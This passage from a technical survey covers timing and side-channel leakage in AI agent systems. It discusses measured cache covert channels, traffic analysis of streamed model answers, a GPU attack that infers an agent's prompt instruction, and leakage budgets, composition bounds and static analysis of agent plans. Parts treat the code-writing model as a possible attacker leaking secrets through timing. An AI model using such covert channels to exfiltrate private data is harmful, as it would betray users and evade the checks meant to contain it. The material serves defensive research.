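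Making every call take 1.5 seconds would be better than any of these, because it leaks nothing and adds only 0.75 seconds on average. Random delays also lose their effect if the attacker can observe repeated calls. With delays of up to 1.6 seconds, the attacker can identify the code from the shortest of 100 calls more than 99% of the time.

### Measurements on seL4

The closest precedent with measurements for these agents is Cock and colleagues' study of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Programs on seL4 need capabilities, in TACIT's sense, to reach memory and other resources. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, but the proof does not cover the fine-grained timing of the hardware. Cock and colleagues measured how much information could leak through that timing.

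The researchers ran two programs that shared no memory and took turns on one processor core. The sender filled a chosen amount of the cache with its own data. The receiver then counted how many blocks of its own data it could touch before its turn ended, usually after a millisecond. A low count meant the sender had pushed out a lot of the receiver's data. The researchers repeated this many times to build a channel table, then calculated its Shannon capacity, the largest Shannon leakage under any prior. On a Samsung Exynos4412 chip, each observation leaked about 7 bits, or about 2,400 bits per second at 333 observations a second.

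They then tested two countermeasures. Instruction-based scheduling ends each turn after a fixed number of instructions rather than a fixed time, so the receiver can't use its turn as a clock. This helps only if the receiver has no other clock. Cache colouring gives each program its own part of the cache. The whole project took about 2,000 hours of observations. The figures below are in bits per second:

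| Processor | Year | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freescale iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| TI DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| TI AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Freescale iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | Not reported | 12 |
| Samsung Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both countermeasures worked much better on simple chips than on complex ones. The Exynos chip, for example, did not end turns at exactly the right instruction, and the delay depended on what the sender had done to the cache. With cache colouring, that chip still leaked 27 bits per second. Clearing another shared part of the processor reduced this to 25, enough to transmit a 1,024-bit key in about 40 seconds.

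A small measured leak can also grow if the attacker finds a better way to measure it. On the AM3358, cache colouring had reduced the leak to 5 bits per second. When Cock and colleagues had the receiver record processor cycles as well, a shift of a few cycles became a difference of a whole turn, and they measured a leak of 2,900 bits per second.

These are worst cases, because the sender was trying to leak. An agent that slows down by accident would probably leak much less. Cock and colleagues think the remaining channels may be small enough then, although they could not be certain. The worst case is the relevant one for TACIT, because it treats the model that writes the code as a possible attacker.

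They also tested an attacker elsewhere on the network. The attacker sent one of two encrypted messages to a server running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and tried to tell from the response time which message it was. Random guessing would succeed half the time. From a neighbouring machine, the attacker was right almost every time after a single response. From 12,000 kilometres away, the attacker was still right up to 63% of the time, although the two processing times differed by only about 10 microseconds and the network added far more noise than that.

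Later researchers have tried to make protection against timing leaks a basic job of the operating system. *Time Protection* (2018) argues that operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory but don't stop them from affecting each other's speed. A system with time protection divides the caches between programs where it can, clears other shared state before switching programs, and makes each switch take the same time. Proving that seL4 does this correctly was still in progress in June 2026, when *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) discussed the remaining obstacles.

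### Watching encrypted answers

Many applications show a model's answer as the model writes it, sending it over the network in pieces. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each piece or when it was sent. McDonald and Bar Or, two Microsoft researchers, tested whether someone watching the network could use the sizes and times to tell what a user had asked about.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each one 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and ran the experiment on 28 models. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. The scoring rewarded classifiers for catching these conversations without raising false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

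Most of this information came from sizes rather than times. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the best score was 98.6% with sizes alone and 76.7% with times alone. Timing mattered more for models that send many tokens together. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sizes alone gave 81.6% and times alone gave 82.8%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms, but they advise caution about this extrapolation. A classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for every real money-laundering conversation. The experiment also covered only one topic and single questions, and longer conversations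 might reveal more.

None of the tested defences worked completely. Adding random text to each piece lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% in one test, and OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted this defence. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o-mini but worked much better for most other models. Injecting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

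An agent can avoid much of this leak because software, rather than a person, reads the quarantined model's answer and can wait for all of it. The provider can therefore send the answer in one piece, padded to a fixed size. An observer would then see only how long the answer took.

### Inferring an approval setting from a shared graphics processor

Fu and colleagues studied an attacker who runs programs on the same graphics processor as an agent but can't see its prompts or answers. The secret was whether the agent's prompt instructed it to ask the user before a consequential action or to act first. The model, a version of Qwen3, sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The instruction affects which experts the model uses, even when the task is the same. The software ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the instruction also affected how long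 the model kept the processor busy.

The attacker repeatedly ran a tiny program and measured how long the agent's work delayed it. In the main test, the attack identified which of two instructions the agent had 94.17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about 0.91 bits of min-entropy leakage, out of a possible 1 bit. The attack was right 88.82% of the time even on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both instructions, so watching its actions would have revealed nothing.

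However, the attack relied on favorable conditions. The attacker knew both possible instructions, the exact tasks and their order, and had already timed the model under each instruction on the same processor. Nobody else was using that part of the processor. The attack also tripled the agent's typical response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator might notice. When the attacker measured less often, the agent took 3.8 seconds and the attacker's accuracy fell to 62.5%.

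Two defences worked well in these tests. An attacker in a separate partition of the same graphics processor detected no activity. Moving the approval rule from the prompt into ordinary software left the attack no better than chance. CaMeL and FIDES already keep their policies outside the model, so this attack would reveal little about those policies. But private text that a quarantined model reads could affect its choice of experts just as an instruction does, and Fu and colleagues did not test that.

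### Taking the same steps for every secret

The most thorough defence is to write code whose steps and memory locations don't depend on the secret. Programmers call this data-oblivious or constant-time code. To find a locker in a directory, for example, the program would read all sixteen entries and keep the one it needs. The instructions must also take the same time for every secret value.

Constant-time code is easy to get wrong. Cock and colleagues tested OpenSSL's official constant-time fix and found that an attacker on a neighbouring machine could still tell two messages apart up to 62% of the time.

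ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues (2025), in *BLACKOUT*, built a processor that enforces the rule against branching on secret data or using it as a memory address. The processor marks secret data in its registers and passes the mark to anything computed from that data. If a program tries to branch on a marked value or use one as an address, the processor stops the program with an error. The error occurs whatever the value is, so it does not leak the secret, whereas a halt inside a branch that depends on a secret can.

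This enforcement slowed test programs by 1.5% on average compared with the same processor without it, and by 23.5% compared with a version that also had no memory protection. These figures don't include any slowdown from rewriting ordinary code to be data-oblivious, because the test programs were already written that way. The prototype ran at 25 MHz, roughly a hundredth the speed of a desktop processor. Its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can measure the machine's power use.

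This approach suits small calculations on a secret, such as comparing a code with a number. Applying it to a whole agent would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to generate the same number of tokens and do the same amount of work for every private document.

### Rounding delays into buckets

A cheaper defence leaves the computation alone and delays its visible result until one of a few fixed times, called buckets. The attacker then learns only which bucket the result fell into. For the sixteen delays in the plan at the start of this section, the choices are:

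| When the second request can leave | Leakage | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready | 4 bits | None |
| After 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 or 1.5 seconds | 2 bits | 0.15 seconds |
| After 0.7 or 1.5 seconds | 1 bit | 0.35 seconds |
| After 1.5 seconds | 0 bits | 0.75 seconds |

Cock and colleagues used a single fixed delay of this kind for OpenSSL. It reduced the attacker's success rate to 57% and added about 10 microseconds to each response, compared with 60 microseconds for the official fix. But because their server slept during the delay, it started losing messages when they arrived at 1,400 a second, rather than 3,000. Letting the server handle other messages during the delay restored most of the capacity, but then the number of messages it could handle depended on the secret.

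With two buckets, each observation can leak up to 1 bit, so 1,000 observations can leak at most 1,000 bits. Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth showed in 2009 that the total can be far smaller for encryption programs that scramble each message with a fresh random number before processing it, so that the attacker doesn't know what the program is working on. Köpf and Geoffrey Smith tightened the result in 2010.

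Suppose the secret determines the probability that a run is slow, this probability stays the same for every run, and the runs are otherwise independent. Then all sequences with the same number of slow runs are equally likely, and their order tells the attacker nothing. Only the number of slow runs matters, and it has 1,001 possible values:

```
leakage from 1,000 runs  ≤  log2(1001)  =  9.97 bits
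```

The true maximum under these conditions is about 5.3 bits, because the number of slow runs also varies by chance.

An agent usually doesn't meet these conditions. If the plan takes longer whenever the code is above a limit that the website supplies, four runs can reveal all 4 bits, as with the locker guide, although the formula gives a bound of only log2 5, or 2.3 bits. Runs also affect one another. A page or prompt that one run leaves in a cache can speed up the next, so the order of fast and slow runs may carry information. A nightly job with a fixed plan and no untrusted input comes closer to meeting the conditions, especially if each run starts with empty caches. For other agents, the safer assumption is that every run can leak a full bit until the whole secret is known.

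### Predicting when requests will leave

Buckets also require a known maximum delay, which model calls and web pages rarely have. If most calls take three seconds but a few take sixty, a single bucket that covers them all makes every call take sixty seconds, and an observer can still detect any call that takes longer.

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more flexible method that can meet any chosen limit on leakage, though it slows the agent down. Software between the agent and the network predicts a schedule for the agent's requests without using the secret. A request that is ready early waits for its slot. If no request is ready in time, the slot stays empty, the attacker learns something, and the software switches to a slower schedule.

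As long as the predictions are right, the timing reveals nothing. If at most one of 1,000 slots is empty, the attacker sees one of 1,001 patterns, which again gives a limit of about 10 bits. With at most two empty slots, there are 500,501 patterns and the limit is about 19 bits. These limits hold even if the runs aren't independent, because they are based on every pattern the attacker could see. The software must still hide the agent's finishing time, for example by filling the remaining slots with dummy requests.

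One simple rule is to double the time between slots after each missed prediction. If the schedule starts at one slot per second, at most 11 predictions can fail in an hour, but after the eleventh the agent can send a request only once every 34 minutes. Returning to a faster schedule would make the agent usable again but also allow more missed predictions, and so more leakage.

Scheduling the agent's requests protects against a website or someone watching the network, whether the delay comes from the plan, a model or the hardware. It does not protect against a program on the same processor, which can measure the agent's work directly. An operator worried about such a program needs to run the agent on separate hardware, or at least in a partition that nobody else can use.

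## How small leaks add up, and budgets that limit them

An agent allowed to leak one bit per run can reveal a 4-bit locker code in four runs. A useful limit therefore has to cover the total, which means adding up the leakage from separate observations, but some measures of leakage can't safely be added.

### When leaks can be added

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a user is a patient at the clinic, and starts out 80% sure that they aren't. Each time the user's agent runs, its timing gives the attacker a yes-or-no hint that is right 75% of the time.

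One hint never changes the attacker's best guess. Even a "yes" raises the probability that the user is a patient only from 20% to 43%. The attacker still guesses "no" and is still right 80% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. With two independent hints, the attacker switches to "yes" if both say so, because the probability is then 69%. The attacker is now right 86.25% of the time:

```
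one hint:   log2(0.80 / 0.80)    =  0 bits
two hints:  log2(0.8625 / 0.80)  =  0.11 bits
```

An operator who multiplied the leakage measured in one run by the number of runs would always report zero, although after ten runs the attacker is right 97% of the time. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) give a similar example in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*. They also prove a safe way to add min-entropy leakage under a fixed prior, but it needs a correction that grows as the prior becomes more uneven. In this example the correction is 2 bits, more than the whole secret.

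Min-capacities can be added without a correction, as long as the observations are independent once the secret is fixed. The reason is that the largest value of a product can't exceed the product of the largest values:

```
sum over y1, y2 of  (largest C1(x, y1) · C2(x, y2))
    ≤  (sum over y1 of largest C1(x, y1)) · (sum over y2 of largest C2(x, y2))
```

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the combined min-capacity is at most the two min-capacities added together. Each hint about the clinic has a min-capacity of log2(0.75 + 0.75), or 0.58 bits:

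| Hints | Attacker's chance of being right | Actual min-entropy leakage | Limit from adding min-capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 2 | 86% | 0.11 bits | 1.17 bits |
| 3 | 87% | 0.12 bits | 1.75 bits |
| 10 | 97% | 0.28 bits | 5.85 bits |

The limit is safe but loose. The attacker starts out right 80% of the time here, so even leaving them certain would leak only 0.32 bits. Adding Shannon leakages also gives a safe limit under the same condition, even with a fixed prior. One hint leaks 0.12 bits by that measure and two leak 0.22 bits, slightly less than twice as much.

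Without independence, the total leak can exceed the sum of the separate leaks. In another example from Kawamoto and colleagues, a system flips a coin and publishes the result, then publishes whether the coin matches a secret bit. Neither message alone reveals anything about the bit, but together they reveal it, so two min-capacities of zero combine to give 1 bit. An agent could accidentally link its runs in a similar way through a cache, a saved memory or a reused random seed.

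Counting outcomes avoids this problem. If one observation has m possible values and another has n, the pair has at most m · n, so together they leak at most log2 m + log2 n bits, however they are related. For the coin, this gives a limit of 2 bits, which is higher than the actual leak but still a valid upper bound.

### Attackers who choose the next question

An attacker who controls a website can use what one run reveals to decide what to test in the next. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin modeled such an attack as a strategy that sets which measurement to make after each possible result, and calculated how much uncertainty about the secret remains after a given number of measurements. They applied the method to timing and power attacks on encryption hardware.

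The attacker can identify the code in four consecutive runs of the plan that takes the boundary between the halls from the attacker's website. If the four runs happen at the same time, the attacker has to choose all four boundaries in advance. Four boundaries divide the codes into five groups, so the attacker's chance of guessing the code is only 5/16.

Four yes-or-no results have at most sixteen combinations, so the limit of 4 bits covers both attacks. Adding min-capacities also gives a valid limit against an adaptive attacker if, at each step, the operator uses the largest min-capacity among the questions the attacker could ask, and if each answer depends only on the secret, the question and fresh randomness. An operator can therefore set a safe total without predicting the attacker's strategy, although an analysis like Köpf and Basin's may show that the real leakage is lower.

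### Answers with few possible values

FIDES makes outcomes easy to count by restricting what the quarantined model can return. Costa and colleagues rank the types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice from three fixed options carries at most log2 3 (about 1.58) bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can use this ranking to decide what to release. It can also let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, since an attacker who wrote the text controls only one bit.

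A policy that allows each yes-or-no answer separately also allows twenty of them, which is enough to single out one record among 2^20, or 1,048,576. The labels in FIDES don't show how many answers have been combined, because combining two labels keeps the higher of their two types, so twenty yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type. Costa and colleagues point out that the agent loop could check the whole history of actions, and a policy could use that history to count answers.

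*L3M*, a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, has a proposed extension that keeps such a count. For each secret label K, *L3M* (2026) adds up the bytes read under that label and the bytes sent out after the agent has read them:

```
leakage of K  ≤  the smaller of (total bytes read, total bytes sent)
```

The comparison between bytes read and bytes sent has to use totals across all steps. Suppose an agent reads a 100-byte password in one step and sends 100 bytes in the next. Comparing step by step would give a leakage of zero, because the first step sends nothing and the second reads nothing. The totals correctly give a limit of 100 bytes.

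An agent can read a lot and still leak little if it sends out only a choice from a menu. In *L3M*'s design, an agent without access to the secret prepares the menu, and the private side picks an item. A choice from 256 items counts as one byte, however much the private side read to make it. If the items depend on the secret, their contents have to be counted too. The limit also fails if information can leave by a route that isn't measured. For example, the private side could pause for a different time before each choice, and a count of bytes would not include the information carried by the pauses.

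### OCELOT's ledger

Counting bytes or options greatly overstates some leaks. A person's full name takes many bytes to send but reveals nothing to an airline that already knows it. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a system whose leak budget instead counts what an attacker could infer. The system runs on the user's machine and intercepts whatever the agent sends to a tool, a website, its long-term memory or a remote language model.

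A small language model, called the defender, reads each outgoing message. It marks the pieces that involve a secret, judges whether the recipient needs them, and proposes one of five treatments for each piece: send it unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out, or drop it. Xie and Li assume that an attacker might trick the defender, so they don't let it approve anything.

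Approval comes from the verifier, an ordinary deterministic program. It checks the defender's labels against signed rules and adds any sensitive fields that the tool's own specification lists. It treats an unlabelled piece as highly sensitive. If a piece might concern several secrets, the verifier charges for the most expensive one, so a wrong label can't easily lower the price. It then applies two rules:

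```
cost of a message  =  trust multiplier · (sum of the charges for its pieces)
send it only if       total so far + cost  ≤  budget
```

The multiplier is 1 for a service that needs the data, 2 for a recipient that may keep records, and 4 for a likely attacker. With a budget of 4 bits, an agent could send a likely attacker at most 1 bit. If a message would exceed the budget, the verifier tries stricter treatments, then refuses or asks the user. It records each approved message in a signed ledger, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

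In Xie and Li's example, an agent with a 4-bit budget books a flight. The search uses none of the budget because it contains no personal details. Buying the ticket uses 2.6 bits because the agent gives the airline the user's name (1.2 bits) and date of birth (1.4 bits). These placeholder values would be far too low for real secrets. A date of birth that could fall on any day in a 50-year period contains about 14 bits.

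To set the real charges, Xie and Li had two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3.5, try to infer secrets from treated text. They measured each inference by how much it raised the probability of the likeliest answer:

```
leakage  =  log2( highest probability afterwards / highest probability beforehand )
```

The charge for a treatment is a high estimate from at least 500 examples, based on whichever model did better each time.

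### How OCELOT compared

Xie and Li tested OCELOT on five sets of tasks, with 4,517 scenarios run five times each. They compared it with two filters that judge one message at a time, FlexGuard and PrivacyChecker, and with AGENTDAM, which estimates leakage but doesn't limit it. They also included CaMeL and RTBAS, another system that tracks labels. The ranges below cover the five sets:

| System | Measured leakage per run | Tasks completed | Runs that leaked over 4 bits |
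|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.27–0.49 bits | 89–93% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.43–0.83 bits | 49–67% | 0% |
| RTBAS | 0.89–2.31 bits | 70–84% | 16.4% |
| PrivacyChecker | 0.72–4.83 bits | 73–89% | 37.9% |
| FlexGuard | 0.81–5.21 bits | 75–90% | 41.3% |
| AGENTDAM | 1.94–6.14 bits | 79–92% | 52.6% |

OCELOT made runs take 18.3% longer and used 1.4 times as many tokens. In a test with runs of up to 50 steps, total leakage exceeded 4 bits between steps 18 and 24 with FlexGuard, PrivacyChecker and AGENTDAM, but levelled off at about 1 bit with OCELOT. Adding a ledger to AGENTDAM cut its overruns from 52.6% to 7.2%. The remaining overruns occurred because AGENTDAM's estimates were sometimes too low, which adding them up doesn't correct.

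The comparison is probably unfair to CaMeL. Xie and Li had it treat every recipient as untrusted unless the task required that recipient to have the data. It completed 51.7% of the AgentDojo tasks in their tests, while Narisetty and colleagues report 77% under attack. The leakage figures also exclude what the agent sent to services that needed the data, though the ledger counts it.

### What the budget guarantees

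OCELOT never exceeded its budget in any of the 22,585 runs. Xie and Li prove that it can't, because the total starts at zero and the verifier adds a charge only if the new total fits within the budget. The proof requires no assumptions about the defender or the accuracy of the charges, and it would hold even if every charge in the table were zero. The runs are therefore good evidence that the software adds up the charges correctly, but they don't show how much an attacker can infer.

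The claim about inference is empirical, and Xie and Li say they have no theorem for it. They tested the charges against two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The charge was at least as large as the measured leakage in 96.6% of cases with the original models and 92.1% with the stronger ones. On 200 runs with realistic data that people had labelled, the figure was 89.4%. The shortfalls were small, averaging 0.06 bits with the stronger models, and an extra safety margin raised the 92.1% and 89.4% figures to about 95%. An attacker with a better model could still infer more.

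Errors can also accumulate. Each charge is meant to be high enough 95% of the time, and Xie and Li note that the guaranteed confidence in a total falls by 5 percentage points for each item in it. With twenty items, the guaranteed confidence is zero, although the charges may well still be high enough in practice.

Their formula can also give a negative result when some secrets are more likely than others. If the first hint about the clinic is "yes", the attacker's confidence in the more likely answer falls from 80% to 57%, and the formula gives −0.49 bits. Soares and colleagues found the same fault in older measures of leakage in a single run. OCELOT assumes by default that all secrets are equally likely, which prevents a negative total. Xie and Li also tested uneven priors and found the charges were high enough about as often as with even ones, but that test used the same formula, so it could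 not have revealed the fault.

Some channels lie outside the budget altogether. Xie and Li exclude:

- physical side channels
- a compromised user, machine or model provider
- attacks that overload OCELOT itself
- inferences from public knowledge alone

What the agent tells its user goes into the record but doesn't count towards the budget.

The charging rule also misses some leaks, because it covers only the contents of messages. The defender might recognise "east hall" as a hint about the locker code and have the verifier charge for it. But the verifier doesn't charge for the number of identical requests for the notices page, or for the time between them. It also charges nothing for a refusal, even if the recipient notices that an expected message never came.

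Finally, each task starts with a new budget. The 4 bits used in the comparison are enough to reveal the whole locker code in one task. For a longer secret, an attacker could collect 4 bits from each of many tasks. To prevent this, the ledger would have to keep a running total for each secret across all tasks.

### Agents that work in sequence

A total is harder to keep when several agents handle a request in turn, each with secrets of its own. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of N agents in which agent i has a secret S_i and passes an output O_i to the next. They suppose that each output reveals at most ε_i about that agent's own secret, by Shannon's measure, and prove a limit on what the final output reveals about all the secrets:

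```
I(O_N; S_1 … S_N)  ≤  2^(N−1) · ε_1  +  …  +  2 · ε_(N−1)  +  ε_N
```

If each of five agents in a chain may leak up to 0.1 bits, the limit on their total leakage is 3.1 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that small leaks grow exponentially along the chain and that early agents need the strictest control.

Their assumptions support a much smaller limit. They assume that the secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the output it receives. If one separates out the last agent's secret first, the total splits into two parts:

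```
I(O_N; S_1 … S_N)  =  I(O_N; S_N)  +  I(O_N; S_1 … S_(N−1) given S_N)
                   ≤  ε_N          +  I(O_(N−1); S_1 … S_(N−1))
```

The inequality holds because the last agent can't reveal more about the earlier secrets than it received. Repeating the step for each agent gives the sum ε_1 + … + ε_N, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. The exponential growth comes from the method of proof, not from the chains themselves.

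The experiments don't show otherwise, because they estimated the average amount that each agent reveals about its own secret. The theorem takes those amounts as given and limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together, which the experiments did not measure. Without special training, the estimated average rose from 0.49 with two LLaMA-7B agents to 1.05 with five on a set of medical questions. Training with a penalty for revealing secrets reduced the five-agent figure to 0.14, but the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%.

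In practice, the theorem's assumptions are a bigger worry than the formula. Suppose two agents receive the same task notes, which include a random bit. The first agent uses that bit to scramble a secret bit and passes on the result, which the second agent unscrambles and outputs. Neither agent's output reveals anything about its own secret, so both formulas give a limit of zero, yet the final output reveals the whole secret bit. The theorem excludes this case because the second agent can learn more about the secret from the notes and the message together than from the message alone. Real agents often share a user's request or a common memory, so an operator can't assume this condition holds. The theorem also assumes that an attacker sees only the final output, but a website may see requests from every agent in the chain.

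### How much leakage to allow

The best-known official limit on leaks is a rate. It comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which set standards for computers that handle classified information. The Orange Book discusses covert channels, which are ways of passing information that a system's designers never intended. It classes a channel that carries more than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommends being able to audit any that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

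These figures make sense for large files. At 1 bit per second, a megabyte takes about three months to leak. But a 128-bit encryption key takes just over two minutes, and the locker code takes four seconds.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) made this objection in *Covert Channels* with a more extreme example. Their channel sends its first bit in one clock tick, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run rate is zero, so it would pass any test based on capacity, but it still delivers a 4-bit message, such as the locker code, without error in 15 ticks.

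The proposed "small message criterion" is meant to be used alongside capacity. It takes into account the length of the secret, how quickly it could get out, and how accurately the attacker would receive it. Accuracy matters because a garbled password may be useless, though an approximate salary may be nearly as useful as the exact figure.

For an agent, the length of the secret and the attacker's acceptable chance of guessing it lead directly to a total:

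```
budget  =  log2( highest acceptable chance / chance before any leak )
```

| Secret, with all values equally likely | Chance before any leak | Highest acceptable chance | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locker code | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 128-bit key | 1 in 2^128 | 1 in a million | 108 bits |

This budget covers every run and every recipient who might share information, for as long as the secret stays in use. It assumes the attacker gets one guess at the PIN, and falls to 5.1 bits if the attacker gets three.

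A budget small enough to protect a short secret may be too small for useful work. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that keeps private documents on the user's computer and deducts what each answer reveals to a cloud model from a budget measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The median answer used 10 nats, and a budget of 16 nats barely affected the quality of the answers. But a secret code with a million possible values contains only 13.8 nats, so a 16-nat budget doesn't guarantee any protection for it. The system never revealed such a code in 48 extraction attempts with that budget, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a leak. A 4-nat budget guarantees only that the probability of the code leaking is at most 0.34.

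A larger leakage budget doesn't always help agents complete more tasks. *MNC* (2026) tested budgets that limit the running total of leakage through messages between agents. Raising the budget from its lowest setting to 1.0 increased the share of tasks completed from 42.1% to 56.7%, but quadrupled the leakage to the most successful attacker, from 0.012 to 0.048. Raising it again to 2.0 increased the leakage to 0.062 without increasing the share of tasks completed.

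When the budget for a PIN or an encryption key runs out, the user can change the secret and start a new total. If the secret can't be changed, as with a diagnosis or a date of birth, the agent has to either stop using it wherever an outsider could observe the effect or ask the user to accept a greater risk.

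## Proving an upper bound by analysing the program

An operator who sets a leakage budget needs to know the most information each run could leak. The amounts OCELOT deducts from the budget are estimates, and a stronger attacker could learn more. If an agent writes its whole plan before reading anything private, an analyst can work out every sequence of calls the plan could make and prove an upper limit on the leakage before the plan runs.

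CaMeL's plans suit static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The planner model finishes the plan before the interpreter reads any private data, so the choice of plan can't depend on that data unless the user put some of it in the request. The plans are also short, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's restricted Python excludes features that are hard to analyse, such as arbitrary `while` loops.

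Counting branches can give a crude but useful bound. A plan with n two-way branches and no loops has at most 2^n paths, so if its calls contain nothing secret, the pattern of calls leaks at most n bits. By Foerster and colleagues' figures, the limit is about 4 bits for an average CaMeL plan on AgentDojo, but about 40 bits for one of their own plans for operating a computer. A 40-bit limit would protect very little.

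A planner that picks each step after seeing the last result leaves much less of a program to analyse, because the next call depends on how a language model responds to the conversation. If it can choose among ten calls at each of twenty steps, an analyst who knows nothing else has to allow for 10^20 sequences, which could leak up to about 66 bits. FIDES allows a tighter bound only until the planner model opens a variable that holds a secret. CaMeL has a milder form of the problem when it replaces a failed plan, because a proof about the first plan doesn't cover the second.

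### A plan with eight traces

Suppose the attacker runs a gateway that relays all the agent's calls, and the planner model writes:

```
code = read_locker_code()
if code >= 12: search_web("clinic")
for i in range(code % 4): fetch_page("notices")
```

The expression `code % 4` is the remainder when the code is divided by 4. A trace is everything the attacker observes in one run, which here means whether the agent searched and how many times it fetched the page. Each code leads to one of eight traces:

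| Times the agent fetches the page | Codes with no search | Codes with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11 | 15 |

The plan is deterministic, so its min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of traces. For Shannon leakage, the analyst also needs the probability of each trace, which is 3/16 without a search and 1/16 with one:

```
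min-capacity     =  log2 8  =  3 bits
Shannon leakage  =  4 · 3/16 · log2(16/3)  +  4 · 1/16 · log2(16)
                 =  1.81 + 1  =  2.81 bits
```

Only the second figure depends on all codes being equally likely. An attacker who runs only the website sees one of four possible counts and learns 2 bits.

### Automating the count

Symbolic execution builds this kind of table automatically. It runs the plan with a symbol, x, in place of the code. At the `if`, and each time the loop could stop or continue, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. The eight paths end with conditions such as "x is at least 12 and x % 4 is 2". A solver discards any path whose conditions contradict each other, and a model counter counts the codes that satisfy each remaining path's conditions. According to *Hyperfuzzing* (2023), Phan, Malacaria and colleagues applied this approach to Java programs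 in 2012, but only to invented examples.

Two paths can look the same to an attacker, for example if both branches fetch the same page, so for min-capacity the tool has to count distinct traces rather than paths or codes. This is projected model counting, which counts the values that some of a formula's variables can take and ignores the others.

An analysis that can't find the exact set of traces can still give a valid upper bound if the set it finds includes every possible trace. Suppose a tool can establish only that the remainder is between 0 and 4. It would allow five counts, each with or without a search, and report log2 10, or 3.32 bits. This is slightly too high but still valid, because the tool's ten traces include all eight real ones. A tool that could establish only that the remainder was at most 15 would report 5 bits, which is also a valid bound but useless for a 4-bit code.

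Missing a trace is worse, because the tool can then report less than the plan leaks. For example, a tool that followed the loop for at most two rounds would find only six traces and report 2.58 bits, which is too low.

Counting traces also gives a sound limit for plans that make random choices, because no probability in the channel table exceeds 1, but the limit may be loose. For the clinic search that happens only half the time, the limit is 1 bit, well above the true min-capacity.

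### Testing a limit with copies of the program

Counting every output of a large program can take too long. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, asked an easier question: can the program produce more than N different outputs? Their method runs N + 1 copies of the program, each with its own secret but all with the same public input. A model checker, which searches for runs that break a stated rule, then looks for secrets that make all the outputs different. To test whether the plan above has more than seven traces, the check would be:

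```
t1 = trace(x1),  t2 = trace(x2),  …,  t8 = trace(x8)
assume:  t1 to t7 are all different
assert:  t8 equals one of t1 to t7
```

The assertion fails for the codes 0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 14 and 15, so the plan has at least eight traces. With nine copies and a limit of eight, no set of codes makes the assertion fail, which proves the 3-bit limit.

A failed check also shows which public input makes the leak possible. In one Linux bug that Heusser and Malacaria studied, the model checker found a huge user-supplied number that made a subtraction wrap around and bypass a length check. For the plan that takes the boundary between the halls from the attacker's website, the same kind of search would cover every boundary the attacker could supply.

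The model checker, CBMC, unrolls each loop to a fixed depth. It can also test whether that depth covers every possible run. If it does, a passed check proves the bound. Otherwise, the result applies only to runs up to that depth.

Heusser and Malacaria tested four Linux kernel bugs in pieces of code 63 to 237 lines long. They showed that each bug leaked at least 6 or 7 bits, which took between 92 seconds and 99 minutes per bug, and proved that the official patch removed the leak for three of the four. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) reports that a 2014 algorithm by Phan and Malacaria produced the same bounds in considerably less time. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes how another tool, sqifc, was used on a Linux function that could return kernel memory along with a domain name. After the patch, sqifc found only one possible output, which proves that the patched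 function leaks nothing.

### Approximate counts

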